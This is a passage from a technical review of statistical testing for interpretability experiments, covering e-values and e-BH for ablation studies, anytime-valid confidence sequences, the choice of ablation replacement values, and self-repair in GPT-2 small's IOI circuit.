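An **e-value** is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The wealth in Teneggi and Sulam's tests of concepts is an example. It started at 1 and grew when bets against the null succeeded. An **e-process** is such a wealth followed over time. Under the null, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the researcher stops betting, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far.

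For an ablation, let the behavior metric be the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and let D_t be the drop in this probability on prompt t when the researcher ablates the component. The null hypothesis is that the average drop is zero or less. Before each prompt, the researcher chooses a stake λ_t between 0 and 1, which may depend on earlier prompts but not on this one. The wealth starts at 1, and each prompt updates it:

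W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t D_t).

Because D_t lies between −1 and 1, the wealth can't become negative. If the null is true, the factor in parentheses is at most 1 on average. The table shows a run of eight prompts with a constant stake of 0.5.

| Prompt | Drop in probability | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.97 |
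| 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.46 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 2.83 |
| 7 | −0.1 | 0.95 | 2.68 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.35 | 3.62 |

Ville's inequality justifies Teneggi and Sulam's threshold of 20 for a test at the 5% level. If the null is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the researcher checks. The rejection stands even if the wealth later falls. If the wealth kept growing at the rate seen in these eight prompts, reaching 20 would take 19 prompts. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) also starts from Ville's inequality.

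The prompts have to be in random order, though. If one template came first and the ablation hurt performance only on that template, the wealth could pass 20 even though the average drop over all the templates was zero.

This bet can't detect an ablation that improves the behavior. When the direction of the effect is unknown, *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) uses two bets, one in each direction. Half of the larger wealth is a valid e-value for an effect of either sign.

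### e-BH and why dependence doesn't matter

Wang and Ramdas (2020) adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. Their procedure, **e-BH**, sets the same thresholds as Teneggi and Sulam's rule for several concepts. It finds the largest k for which k of the K components have e-values of at least K/(αk), and reports those k components.

With 89 candidates and α = 0.05, a component reported alone needs an e-value of 89/0.05 = 1,780. If the procedure reports six components, each needs about 297. The number of prompts needed grows much more slowly than the threshold because wealth grows exponentially when there is a real effect. At the pace of the run above, wealth would reach 297 after 36 prompts and 1,780 after 47, compared with 19 prompts to reach the threshold for a single test.

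The FDR guarantee holds for any dependence between the e-values. Suppose e-BH reports R components. Each has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. The share of false positives is the sum of 1/R over the reported components whose null is true, so it is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all components whose null is true. There are at most K of these e-values, and each has an expected value of at most 1. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent, so the expected share of false positives, which is the FDR, is at most α.

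A guarantee that holds under dependence is useful here because ablations run on the same prompts have correlated results, especially when the latents are near-duplicates. The guarantee also degrades slowly when the e-values are slightly wrong. If they average 1.1 under the null instead of 1, the bound on the FDR rises from 5% to 5.5%. The corresponding bound for knockoffs can rise much faster.

e-BH has lower power than Benjamini–Hochberg. Patra and Jha simulated 20 independent outcomes, three of which had real effects. Benjamini–Hochberg detected about 1.5 of the three on average, while e-BH detected 0.43 or 0.62, depending on how they constructed the e-values. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore the better choice for a researcher who fixes the number of prompts beforehand and has independent or positively related p-values.

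Closed e-BH, a newer version, recovers some of the lost power without extra assumptions. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Bringing closure to FDR control* that it reports everything e-BH does and often more. With e-values of 60, 39 and 11 at α = 0.05, for example, closed e-BH reports all three components. Ordinary e-BH reports two, because the third would need an e-value of at least 20. (The paper says one, but 39 is above the threshold of 30 for reporting two.) Closed e-BH would hardly help with a single discovery among 89 candidates, because the average of all 89 e-values would still have to reach 20.

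### Following promising components

A researcher can also use the results so far to decide which component to test next. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2021) proves that e-BH still controls the FDR, whatever rule the researcher uses to choose components and to stop. Choosing components this way makes the p-values depend on each other in complicated ways, so Benjamini–Hochberg would have to run at a level of about 0.009 to guarantee an FDR of 5%, even if the components' results are independent.

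With a single test, a researcher can use the highest wealth reached so far, but with e-BH they have to use each component's current wealth. A latent can therefore be on the list of discoveries after 200 prompts and off it after 300. Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed an example in which using the highest values raised the FDR to about 1.08 times the target. Shrinking the highest values, for instance to their square root minus 1, fixes this, but a lone discovery among 89 would then require a wealth of about 3.2 million instead of 1,780, which takes twice as many prompts.

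Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, point out that the bets on each component must be fair even to someone who has seen the results for all the other components. The bets are fair if the researcher draws a new prompt each time and ablates all the components on it before moving on. They may not be fair if the researcher tests one latent on a list of 500 prompts and then tests a similar latent on the same list. The first latent's results suggest which prompts will show an effect when the second is ablated, so the researcher could stop just before a run of prompts on which the bets would lose.

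The researcher also has to fix the number of candidates, or an upper limit on it, in advance. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this requirement in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, where they searched for behavior patterns of whole models, such as how often an image generator draws orange cats. Searches guided by language models had an FDR of 40–95%. Adding e-BH brought this close to the 10% target, but the searches then found 36% fewer real patterns with the same number of queries, half of which went to testing. Their method, DISCO, lets the number of candidates depend on the results. In exchange, the search gets only rough information about the strength of the evidence for each pattern and must stop testing each pattern at preset limits.

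### Six latents out of 89

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* applies e-BH to SAE latents. According to the abstract, listed for ICML 2026, Khera built an e-process for each latent from paired runs with and without an ablation. Khera aimed to test whether each latent is causally necessary while letting researchers stop at any sample size.

Khera first tried the method on a synthetic task with known answers, where it made no false discoveries in ten runs at α = 0.05. This fits the guarantee, but ten runs are too few to measure the error rate. Even if each run had a 10% chance of producing a false discovery, all ten would be clean 35% of the time. The method found features in proportion to the size of their effects, so it probably missed many of the weak ones.

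Khera then tested 89 latents from public SAEs for GPT-2 small on IOI. At the same α, e-BH selected six. Unless Khera used a boosted version of e-BH, each of the six must have had an e-value of at least 297. If the e-processes are valid, this is strong evidence that these latents contribute to the behavior.

The abstract doesn't report how large the contributions are, and an e-value doesn't measure effect size. With enough prompts, even an average drop of 0.001 produces a huge e-value. To support necessity in the sense of a minimum effect, Khera would have to bet against the hypothesis that the average drop is at most the chosen margin. The abstract doesn't give a margin, the number of prompts, the replacement value or the source of the 89 candidates. If Khera picked them because ablating them had large effects, the tests would need new prompts. Five of the six latents have published interpretations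 that fit the task, which is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how unusual this is without the same figure for the other 83.

Khera also reports that Gaussian knockoffs found nothing in the same data. This doesn't show that e-values are more powerful than knockoffs, because the e-processes tested the intervention null and the knockoffs tested the conditional null. A latent with an exact duplicate could pass the first test but not the second.

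If Khera ran knockoff+ at a target of 0.05, the procedure also could not have reported just six latents, because it had to report at least 20 or none. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas note that knockoffs can be rewritten as a form of e-BH, which gives the same minimum. Each reported latent gets an e-value of 89 divided by one plus the number of latents with W at or below −t, so no e-value can exceed 89. To report k latents, e-BH requires each to have an e-value of at least 1,780/k, which is 89 or less only if k is at least 20. If only six latents had a real effect, reporting nothing would usually be the right outcome.

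Using a normal distribution may have further hurt the knockoffs' performance, since SAE latents are zero on most inputs. A fairer comparison would apply Benjamini–Hochberg to p-values from the same ablations. Both procedures would then test the same null hypothesis, and any difference in results would come from using e-values.

### Intervals that stay valid

An e-value can show that an effect exists, but a claim of necessity also needs an estimate of the effect's size. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals for this estimate. The researcher specifies a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1, then estimates the average score over random draws from both distributions.

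If the researcher fixes the number of runs n beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for this average with a half-width of

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where 1 − δ is the confidence level. For a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), which comes to 738 runs. The formula needs no assumption about the distribution of the scores beyond their range, but it does not allow the researcher to keep checking and stop early.

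A **confidence sequence** allows results to be checked as the data arrive. It gives an interval for every sample size, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true average. Asiaee's simplest version applies Hoeffding's inequality at each sample size n with an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²), and these allowances add up to δ over all n. A half-width of 0.05 then takes about 4,170 runs, compared with 738 when the sample size is fixed in advance.

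Asiaee's second version, based on *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), is much more efficient. It runs a separate bet against every candidate value m of the average, with wealth

K_n(m) = (1 + λ_1(Y_1 − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m)),

where Y_t is the score on run t. The interval contains every m against which the wealth is still below 20. When the scores vary little, the bets against wrong values grow quickly and the interval becomes narrow.

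Asiaee reports that betting reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10–30. In one experiment, Asiaee kept the 256 most variable of the 512 units in a layer of a small digit classifier, then replaced some activations in both versions of the network with activations from another image. The two versions gave the same answer in about 99% of runs. Certifying that the true agreement rate was at least 90% took 64 runs with betting and 1,141 with the Hoeffding sequence.

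Most of this saving arises because the Hoeffding sequence is so inefficient. It took 889 runs to certify even an uncompressed copy, which always agrees with the original. Betting took 64, because Asiaee caps the stakes at one half. An ordinary binomial test would need only 29 such runs, since 0.9²⁹ is below 0.05, but the researcher would have to fix that number in advance. So betting makes it practical to monitor an experiment, but it doesn't need fewer runs than a well-chosen test with a fixed sample size.

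The intervals had at least their stated coverage when Asiaee checked them after every 10 runs and stopped as soon as they excluded a value chosen beforehand. Over 500 experiments, the 95% betting intervals contained the true average 96.6% of the time, and the 90% betting intervals 93.0%. The Hoeffding intervals always contained it, which again shows how wide they are.

### Reweighting and the IOI results

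Asiaee's framework also lets the researcher concentrate on interventions that seem to cause failures. Suppose a claim covers ten equally likely kinds of intervention, and one seems to cause failures. The researcher assigns 30% of the runs to that kind and draws the other 70% from the original distribution, so that kind makes up 37% of the runs instead of 10%. The researcher then weights each score from that kind by 0.10/0.37 = 0.27 and every other score by 0.10/0.07 = 1.43, so the weighted average still estimates the original quantity. Because some runs always come from the original distribution, the weights can't become very large.

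In Asiaee's tests, reweighting preserved the estimate but didn't save any runs. To show that a compressed network had a fidelity below 70%, plain random sampling took a median of 88 runs, a sampler that updated itself from past failures took 118, and one with fixed preferences took 201. To certify a fidelity of at least 90%, the medians were 1,217, 3,800 and 1,708, respectively. Each median comes from only five repetitions. The self-updating sampler also changed its preferences only after every 100 runs, so in the first task it typically stopped soon after its first update. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well such updating works.

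Asiaee then applied the method to IOI in GPT-2 small. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt that lowers the logit difference and restored a set of heads to their activations from the normal prompt. Asiaee then measured the share of the lost logit difference that this recovered, clipped to between 0 and 1.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Runs to certify at least 90% | Runs to certify at least 95% |
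|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The Hoeffding sequence needed about 1,900 runs to certify 90% recovery for the three largest sets and certified nothing for the other two within 2,000 runs.

These results support sufficiency, not necessity. Restoring three Name Mover heads brought back 96% of the logit difference, but ablating all the Name Movers in a normal run lowers it by only 5%. The results are compatible because the restored activations already contain what earlier heads computed about the names, while in a normal run other heads can compensate for the ablated Name Movers. To test necessity with Asiaee's method, one would corrupt the heads in a normal run and score them by the share of the logit difference lost.

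Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction for scans of many components. With all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a candidate value would then leave the interval only when the wealth against it reached 2,880. Asiaee estimates effect sizes without controlling the FDR, and names e-BH as the next improvement. Khera's study does control the FDR across latents, but its abstract reports no effect sizes.

### Refuting necessity with an upper bound

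An upper confidence bound can refute a claim of necessity, like the one-sided version of an equivalence test. Suppose a researcher claims that ablating head 9.9 changes GPT-2 small's answer from right to wrong on at least 10% of IOI prompts. Each prompt scores 1 if the answer changes this way and 0 otherwise, so the score needs no clipping. If the answer changes on 30 of 738 prompts, the rate is 4.1% and the Hoeffding upper bound is 9.1%. The bound is below 10%, so it refutes the claim at its confidence level.

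Betting lets the researcher stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To bet against the claim that at least 10% of answers change, the researcher starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 16/15 for each unchanged answer and by 0.4 for each changed one. These factors average 1 if the true rate is exactly 10%, and less if it is higher. Forty-seven unchanged answers in a row would bring the wealth above 20 and reject the claim. Each changed answer adds about 14 to the number of unchanged ones required. If the true rate is 4%, the bet will take around 120 prompts, roughly what a binomial test needs for 80% power.

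If the true rate is 9%, wealth will usually shrink with these stakes, and even the best stakes would need about 5,000 prompts to bring it to 20. A wealth that stays below 20 is therefore no evidence that the head is necessary. To support that claim, the researcher must bet against a rate of 10% or less, or use a confidence sequence, which can show that the rate is above or below 10%. While 10% remains in the interval, the researcher can keep adding prompts without weakening the guarantee.

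### Choices that error control can't make

All these guarantees concern the average of one score over the chosen inputs and interventions, and each estimate below is correct for its own score and interventions. In Asiaee's digit experiment, raising the probability of swapping each activation from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the compressed network's fidelity from 99% to 69%. At the higher probability, changing the metric lowered the estimated fidelity of a fixed network from 67% to 58%, and the two intervals did not overlap.

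*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) planned 18,480 combinations of discovery method, ablation, metric and other settings for a single task, IOI in GPT-2 small. A researcher who tries five replacement values on each of 89 latents and keeps the best results has tested 445 hypotheses, so a lone discovery needs an e-value of 8,900 instead of the 1,780 required for 89. This correction accounts for the extra attempts, but it doesn't determine which replacement value matches the claim.

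## How the choice of ablation and self-repair change the verdict

An ablation replaces a component's output with another value, and the resulting drop in performance depends partly on that value and partly on how later components respond. The same component can therefore appear necessary in one experiment and unnecessary in another, even if neither experiment contains a statistical error.

### What each replacement value leaves in place

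| Replacement | Value | Question behind it | Distance from normal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the component outputs nothing? | Large if the component is never near zero |
| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | What if it carries only what all prompts share? | Usually smaller, but the average may not occur on any prompt |
| Resample | Its activation on a random other prompt | What if it carries information about the wrong prompt? | The value is normal, but may conflict with the other activations |
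| Counterfactual | Its activation on a matched prompt with the key information changed | What if only that information is different or missing? | Usually the smallest, because most of the prompt stays the same |

The first three remove all information about the current prompt. A counterfactual value keeps some of it, such as the prompt's length and grammar, so using one tests the narrower claim that the component supplies the information that changed.

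Replacing an activation with zero sometimes changes the output less than replacing it with its mean. Suppose one component's activation is 9 on half the prompts and 11 on the other half, and the output is the activation minus 10. A second component's activation is 0 on 90% of prompts and 10 on the rest, and a later unit outputs 1 if that activation is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average squared change in the output.

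| Activation | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 11 | 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Usually 0, sometimes 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

In the first case, zero ablation does enormous damage because the later computation relies on an activation near 10. In the second case, mean ablation sets the activation to 1, which switches the later unit on for every prompt. Many SAE latents resemble the second case.

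### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from the question of how well the model could do the task without the component. They distinguish two ways in which an ablation does damage. **Deletion** removes information that later layers need. **Spoofing** gives later layers false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, their **optimal ablation** uses the constant that changes the model's output least:

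a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X; a), M(X))].

Here X is a random prompt from the task, M(X) is the model's normal output, M(X; a) is its output when the component has the value a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. The damage from the ablation is the minimum expected difference, Δ_opt = E[L(M(X; a*), M(X))].

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than a*, the constant a that minimizes the expected loss g(a). If the replacement is drawn at random, as in resample ablation, the expected loss is the average of g over the possible draws, which can't be below the minimum. Because a* contains no information about the individual prompt, zero, mean and resample ablation delete no more information than it does. Any extra damage they do comes from spoofing. In the first toy case, this extra damage is 100 of the 101 units.

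Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts.

| Method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Resample | 18% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing. The ranking of components changed too, so a stricter threshold for zero ablation wouldn't solve the problem. Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard because it leaves some information in place. The loss also counts any change in the output, even one that improves the logit difference, so a claim about the logit difference requires measuring it separately.

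The choice of ablation also changes the verdict on the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Li and Janson searched for circuits that did less damage than this one when everything outside the circuit was ablated. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did 29% less damage. With the other methods, they found circuits that had fewer edges and did 84–85% less damage. They take the smaller improvement as support for optimal ablation because careful study had probably identified the important components, but this argument assumes part of what the comparison was supposed to test.

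A constant can still supply whatever all the prompts have in common. If the right answer were "Mary" on every prompt, the best constant could raise the score of "Mary", and a head that copies names would look unnecessary. Varying the names prevents this. The researcher has to fit the constant by gradient descent, so they should measure the damage on prompts that weren't used in the fit. When they ablate several components together, the best constant for each depends on the others, so each new set of components needs a new fit.

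Trying a second replacement value takes less work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, and its conclusions held. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used zero ablation on heads that became active when models learned to reason. Zeroing 5 to 10 of these heads lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 30.0% to 26.6%, but raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The contest has only 30 problems, so the smaller model lost one problem and the larger model gained four.

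In the smaller model, zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the score on all four benchmarks to exactly 0. Either every benchmark depends on those heads, or zeroing them broke the model as a whole. Mean or optimal ablation could help distinguish between these explanations.

### Behavior that survives an ablation

Even when an ablation uses a sensible replacement value, the behavior may survive because other components' contributions change. Researchers call this self-repair. In a well-known example from the IOI circuit, other heads made up for the missing Name Movers. Wang and colleagues called these heads Backup Name Movers because they normally don't copy the name to the output.

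In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) similarly found that when they ablated a whole attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and might be expected to encourage backups. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the model's top candidate for the next word.

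*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) described two self-repair mechanisms that don't require a backup component. One is LayerNorm, which rescales the sum of the components' outputs to a standard size before later layers read it. If two outputs at right angles have lengths 3 and 4, their sum has length 5, and rescaling the sum to length 1 reduces the second output's length to 0.8. If the first output is removed, the second is rescaled to length 1.0 instead.

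The other mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose component P adds x to a word's score, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7x. Ablating P removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3x. That was P's net effect before the ablation too, and no other component took over its function. A researcher who looked only at P's direct contribution would expect a drop of x and count the missing 0.7x as self-repair.

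### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general happens because later components already oppose the ablated one, and ablation releases that opposition. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed in one detail. They measured behavior by the verdict margin, which is the average score of the words for the right verdict minus the average score of the words for the wrong one. In each model they identified a **core** of one or two neurons that reliably supported the right verdict.

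Let a be a core neuron's activation on a prompt, a′ its activation on the partner prompt, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with v corresponds to a **dose** of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's activation, and a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, where it no longer distinguishes the two statements.

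Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation then has a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal, and 1.5 on the false statement, which strengthens the normal signal. Zeroing the neuron would therefore make both statements look false. If the neuron's mean activation over the dataset is 2.5, mean ablation has a dose of −0.25 on the true statement. For a pair with activations of 3.1 and 2.9, the same mean gives a dose of −5 on the first statement. In the study, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1.

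Ahmad and colleagues also calculated the doses for IOI, using pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. Mean ablation of head 9.9 had a median dose of about 0, and only 8% of pairs fell outside the range from −1 to 1. For head 9.6, the median was also close to 0, but 40% of pairs fell outside that range. Mean ablation is therefore a fairly neutral test of head 9.9 but often an extreme one for head 9.6.

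They then measured how later neurons and other small units respond to the dose. A unit's contribution E is the amount by which the verdict margin falls when the unit takes the value it would have on the partner prompt, with the core at the matching dose there. According to their **affine law**, the contribution follows a straight line for doses between −1 and 1:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

"Own" is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. Units with a negative γ are counterweights, which work against the core's signal, and units with a positive γ are relays, which pass it on.

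For one counterweight neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line for true statements has an own contribution of −0.33 and a γ of −0.73. The neuron contributes −1.06 to the margin in the normal network, −0.33 when the core is neutral and +0.40 when the core is reversed. A researcher who compared only the normal and ablated networks would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73, which looks like self-repair. If the law is right, the contribution rose only because ablation removed the signal that the neuron was opposing.

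Of the 81 later units examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with the false discovery rate controlled at 5%. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

### How far the dose study reaches

Ahmad and colleagues describe the 68 units as following the affine law, but they counted units using a test for a nonzero slope, which doesn't show that the response is a straight line. Interpolating between neighboring doses predicted the intermediate contributions about four times as well as the line did, by a standard measure of squared error. The response is smooth and roughly linear, which is evidence against a sudden switch in these units.

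They also report that the core carries 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They measured this by reversing the core's signal, which moves it twice as far as neutralizing it does. If the margin responds almost linearly, neutralizing the core would reduce the margin by only about 27%. Even after the reversal, 43–47% of the margin remained, so on average the models still favored the right verdict. The core matters a great deal, but these results are not evidence that the models need it to judge the statements.

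The main experiments cover one task and one answer position. The units all had weights linked to words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be very different elsewhere. Beyond doses of ±1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds. Some ordinary ablations fall in that range.

The test on IOI used components that other researchers had identified. Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose of heads 9.6 and 9.9 and looked at ten heads in the two later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, which earlier work had found to suppress the predicted word, had a slope of −0.89, while the next strongest slope was −0.13. Two of the seven backup heads in those layers had no measurable slope. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their account would not fit a component that starts working only after an ablation, and that they haven't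 ruled out such components.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the IOI backups as dormant, but its measurements fit a standing response fairly well. The eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before any ablation, and 1.68 after the researchers removed the three Name Movers. Their response also grew step by step as more Name Movers were removed. LayerNorm rescaling doesn't explain most of the backups' growth in importance, because about 80% of it remained when the researchers held the rescaling fixed.

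### When either component suffices

Single ablations can miss a necessary group of components because of self-repair, whatever its mechanism. Suppose components A and B both carry the right name, and the network answers correctly if at least one of them works. The table compares this network with one in which each component provides half the performance and another that needs both components.

| Loss of performance after removing | Either suffices | Each provides half | Both required |
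|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint loss minus the two single losses | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the first network, ablating A or B alone has the same effect as ablating a component that does nothing, and testing more prompts won't distinguish them. Only ablating both reveals that the behavior depends on them. The set {A, B} is therefore necessary, although neither member is necessary by itself. B is necessary once A is gone, and Wang and colleagues used this weaker sense of necessity for their minimality criterion.

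Duplicates cause the same problem for conditional tests, but an experimenter can remove both copies. Cho and colleagues ablated single-word latents one at a time, so they could have found small effects even if groups of those latents matter.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) studies pieces of weight matrices and defines their importance in terms of joint removal. Pieces are unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same when the researcher ablates any or all of them, fully or partially. A and B therefore can't both be unimportant, because removing both changes the output. But either one can be unimportant as long as the other isn't, and in a symmetrical case like this the definition gives no reason to prefer A or B.

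The IOI circuit falls between the first two columns of the table. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

### Searching for the right set

A group of n components has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets. Quirke measured all 31 subsets for groups of five heads in three language models. This took 45–90 minutes on one A100 GPU for each combination of model and task. At that rate, ten heads would take 25–50 hours, and twenty heads would take three to six years.

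The table compares single and joint ablations for six of these groups. The losses are in nats of log-probability of the right answer.

| Model and task | Sum of the five single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.385 | 0.364 |
| Qwen, digit properties | 0.286 | 0.242 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.184 | 0.166 |
| Llama, digit properties | 0.631 | 0.545 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 1.062 | 0.951 |
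| Mistral, digit properties | 0.718 | 0.543 |

In every group, the joint loss is 5–24% smaller than the sum of the individual losses, whereas backups would make it larger. This doesn't show that self-repair is rare, because Quirke chose heads that hurt task performance when ablated individually. A backup with no effect of its own was therefore very unlikely to be included.

Another group of heads gave a puzzling result in Qwen, where ablating head 25 in the first layer damaged performance on factual questions by 5.27 nats more than on any other task. Yet ablating that head together with four others did only 0.40 nats of damage. If both figures are right, removing more heads undid most of the damage. That would make more sense if much of the original damage came from spoofing, since Quirke used zero ablation.

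Gong and colleagues avoid testing every subset by starting from a set S that is already known to matter. For each remaining head, they measure the effect of ablating it in the normal network and again after removing S, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This takes two runs per candidate on each prompt, plus two shared reference runs. The growth includes every interaction between the head and members of S, so they don't need to test the combinations separately.

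On IOI, this ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the normal network. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score to 0.40, so the result depended on removing the right heads. The method worked less well on a wider range of mechanisms. In 11 of 12 cases, the growth in a head's effect was positively correlated with how much repair the head did, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

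A greedy search, which doesn't need a known set, adds at each step the head whose removal does the most further damage. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared this search with a screen of individual heads in five models that had to copy a domain name or IP address from a prompt. The two methods found sets that were equally damaging to remove but had only 3–5 of 20 heads in common. So a set of heads whose removal damages a behavior may not be the only such set.

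A greedy search needs at most 255 joint ablations to choose ten heads from 30 candidates, while an exhaustive search needs about 30 million. But a greedy search would miss A and B in the either-suffices network, because its first step ablates each component alone, and ablating only A or only B does no damage. Kadir and colleagues also drew their 30 candidates from the heads with the largest single effects, which would exclude a completely hidden backup.

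Each set a researcher considers adds another test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A Bonferroni correction for all the pairs requires a p-value below about 0.000005. With e-BH at 5%, a single reported pair needs an e-value of about 206,000, compared with 2,880 for a single reported head. If the effects are equally strong, reaching the higher value takes about 54% more prompts. The bigger obstacle is that testing all the pairs takes about 70 times as many ablations as testing all the heads.

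Researchers can avoid most of this correction by searching for a set on one group of prompts and testing it on another. They should also test random sets of the same size. To claim that the whole set is needed, they must also check that removing only part of it doesn't do the same damage.

A researcher could also run joint ablations down a tree of clusters, as CUTTIE does with tests on recorded activations. If A and B were in the same small cluster, the procedure would correctly report the pair but neither member alone. If they were in distant branches, it would report only a large cluster containing both. It could also stop too early if a cluster contained heads with opposite effects, such as Name Movers and the heads that suppress names.

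### A flaw in the test or a fact about the component

According to Gong and colleagues, self-repair makes single ablations underestimate both the component and its backups. On this view, the quantity of interest is what the component contributes during a normal run. One way to estimate it is to ablate the component while holding the compensating heads at their normal outputs. When Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers and froze the eight backups in this way, the logit difference fell by 0.85, compared with 0.28 without the freezing.

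The other view is that the small drop is correct and the component was dispensable. Li and Janson implicitly take this view when they ask how well the model can perform at best without a component, because they change only that component's value and let the rest of the network respond. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous capability by deleting heads also has to account for this response, since the capability may survive.

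A claim of necessity is about what happens without the component, so the measured effect should include self-repair. A small drop doesn't show that the component contributes nothing in a normal run, or rule out that it belongs to a set of components that are jointly necessary. The replacement value also has to be reasonably neutral. If it reverses the component's signal, components that normally counteract that signal will respond more strongly than they would if the information were only removed.

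These choices can reverse the verdict on whether the Name Movers account for at least a tenth of GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and found a 5% drop, which counts against that claim. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and different prompts and found an 11% drop, which narrowly supports it. With the backups frozen, the drop was 33%. This is evidence that the network normally relies on the Name Movers, but the network would not by itself produce a state where the Name Movers are gone and the backups behave as if they were still there.

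## Checks with randomized networks and repeated analyses

A researcher who had run only one version of the Name Mover experiment could not have told from its p-value that other versions could reverse the conclusion. Researchers can also check an analysis as a whole in two ways. They can run it on a network known to lack the mechanism and see whether it still detects one, and they can repeat it on the real network with different choices that a competent colleague might have made.

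### A network with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis involved many tests without correcting for their number, so some brain regions seemed to respond.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model from Google. The researchers gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from movie reviews. They averaged each layer's activations over each sentence and correlated the main directions of variation in these averages with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction.

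A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and this result is harder to dismiss. Random layers scramble the word vectors but don't erase them, so the average over a sentence still reflects which words it contains, and a word like "terrible" helps predict the label. More data would only make the result more significant.

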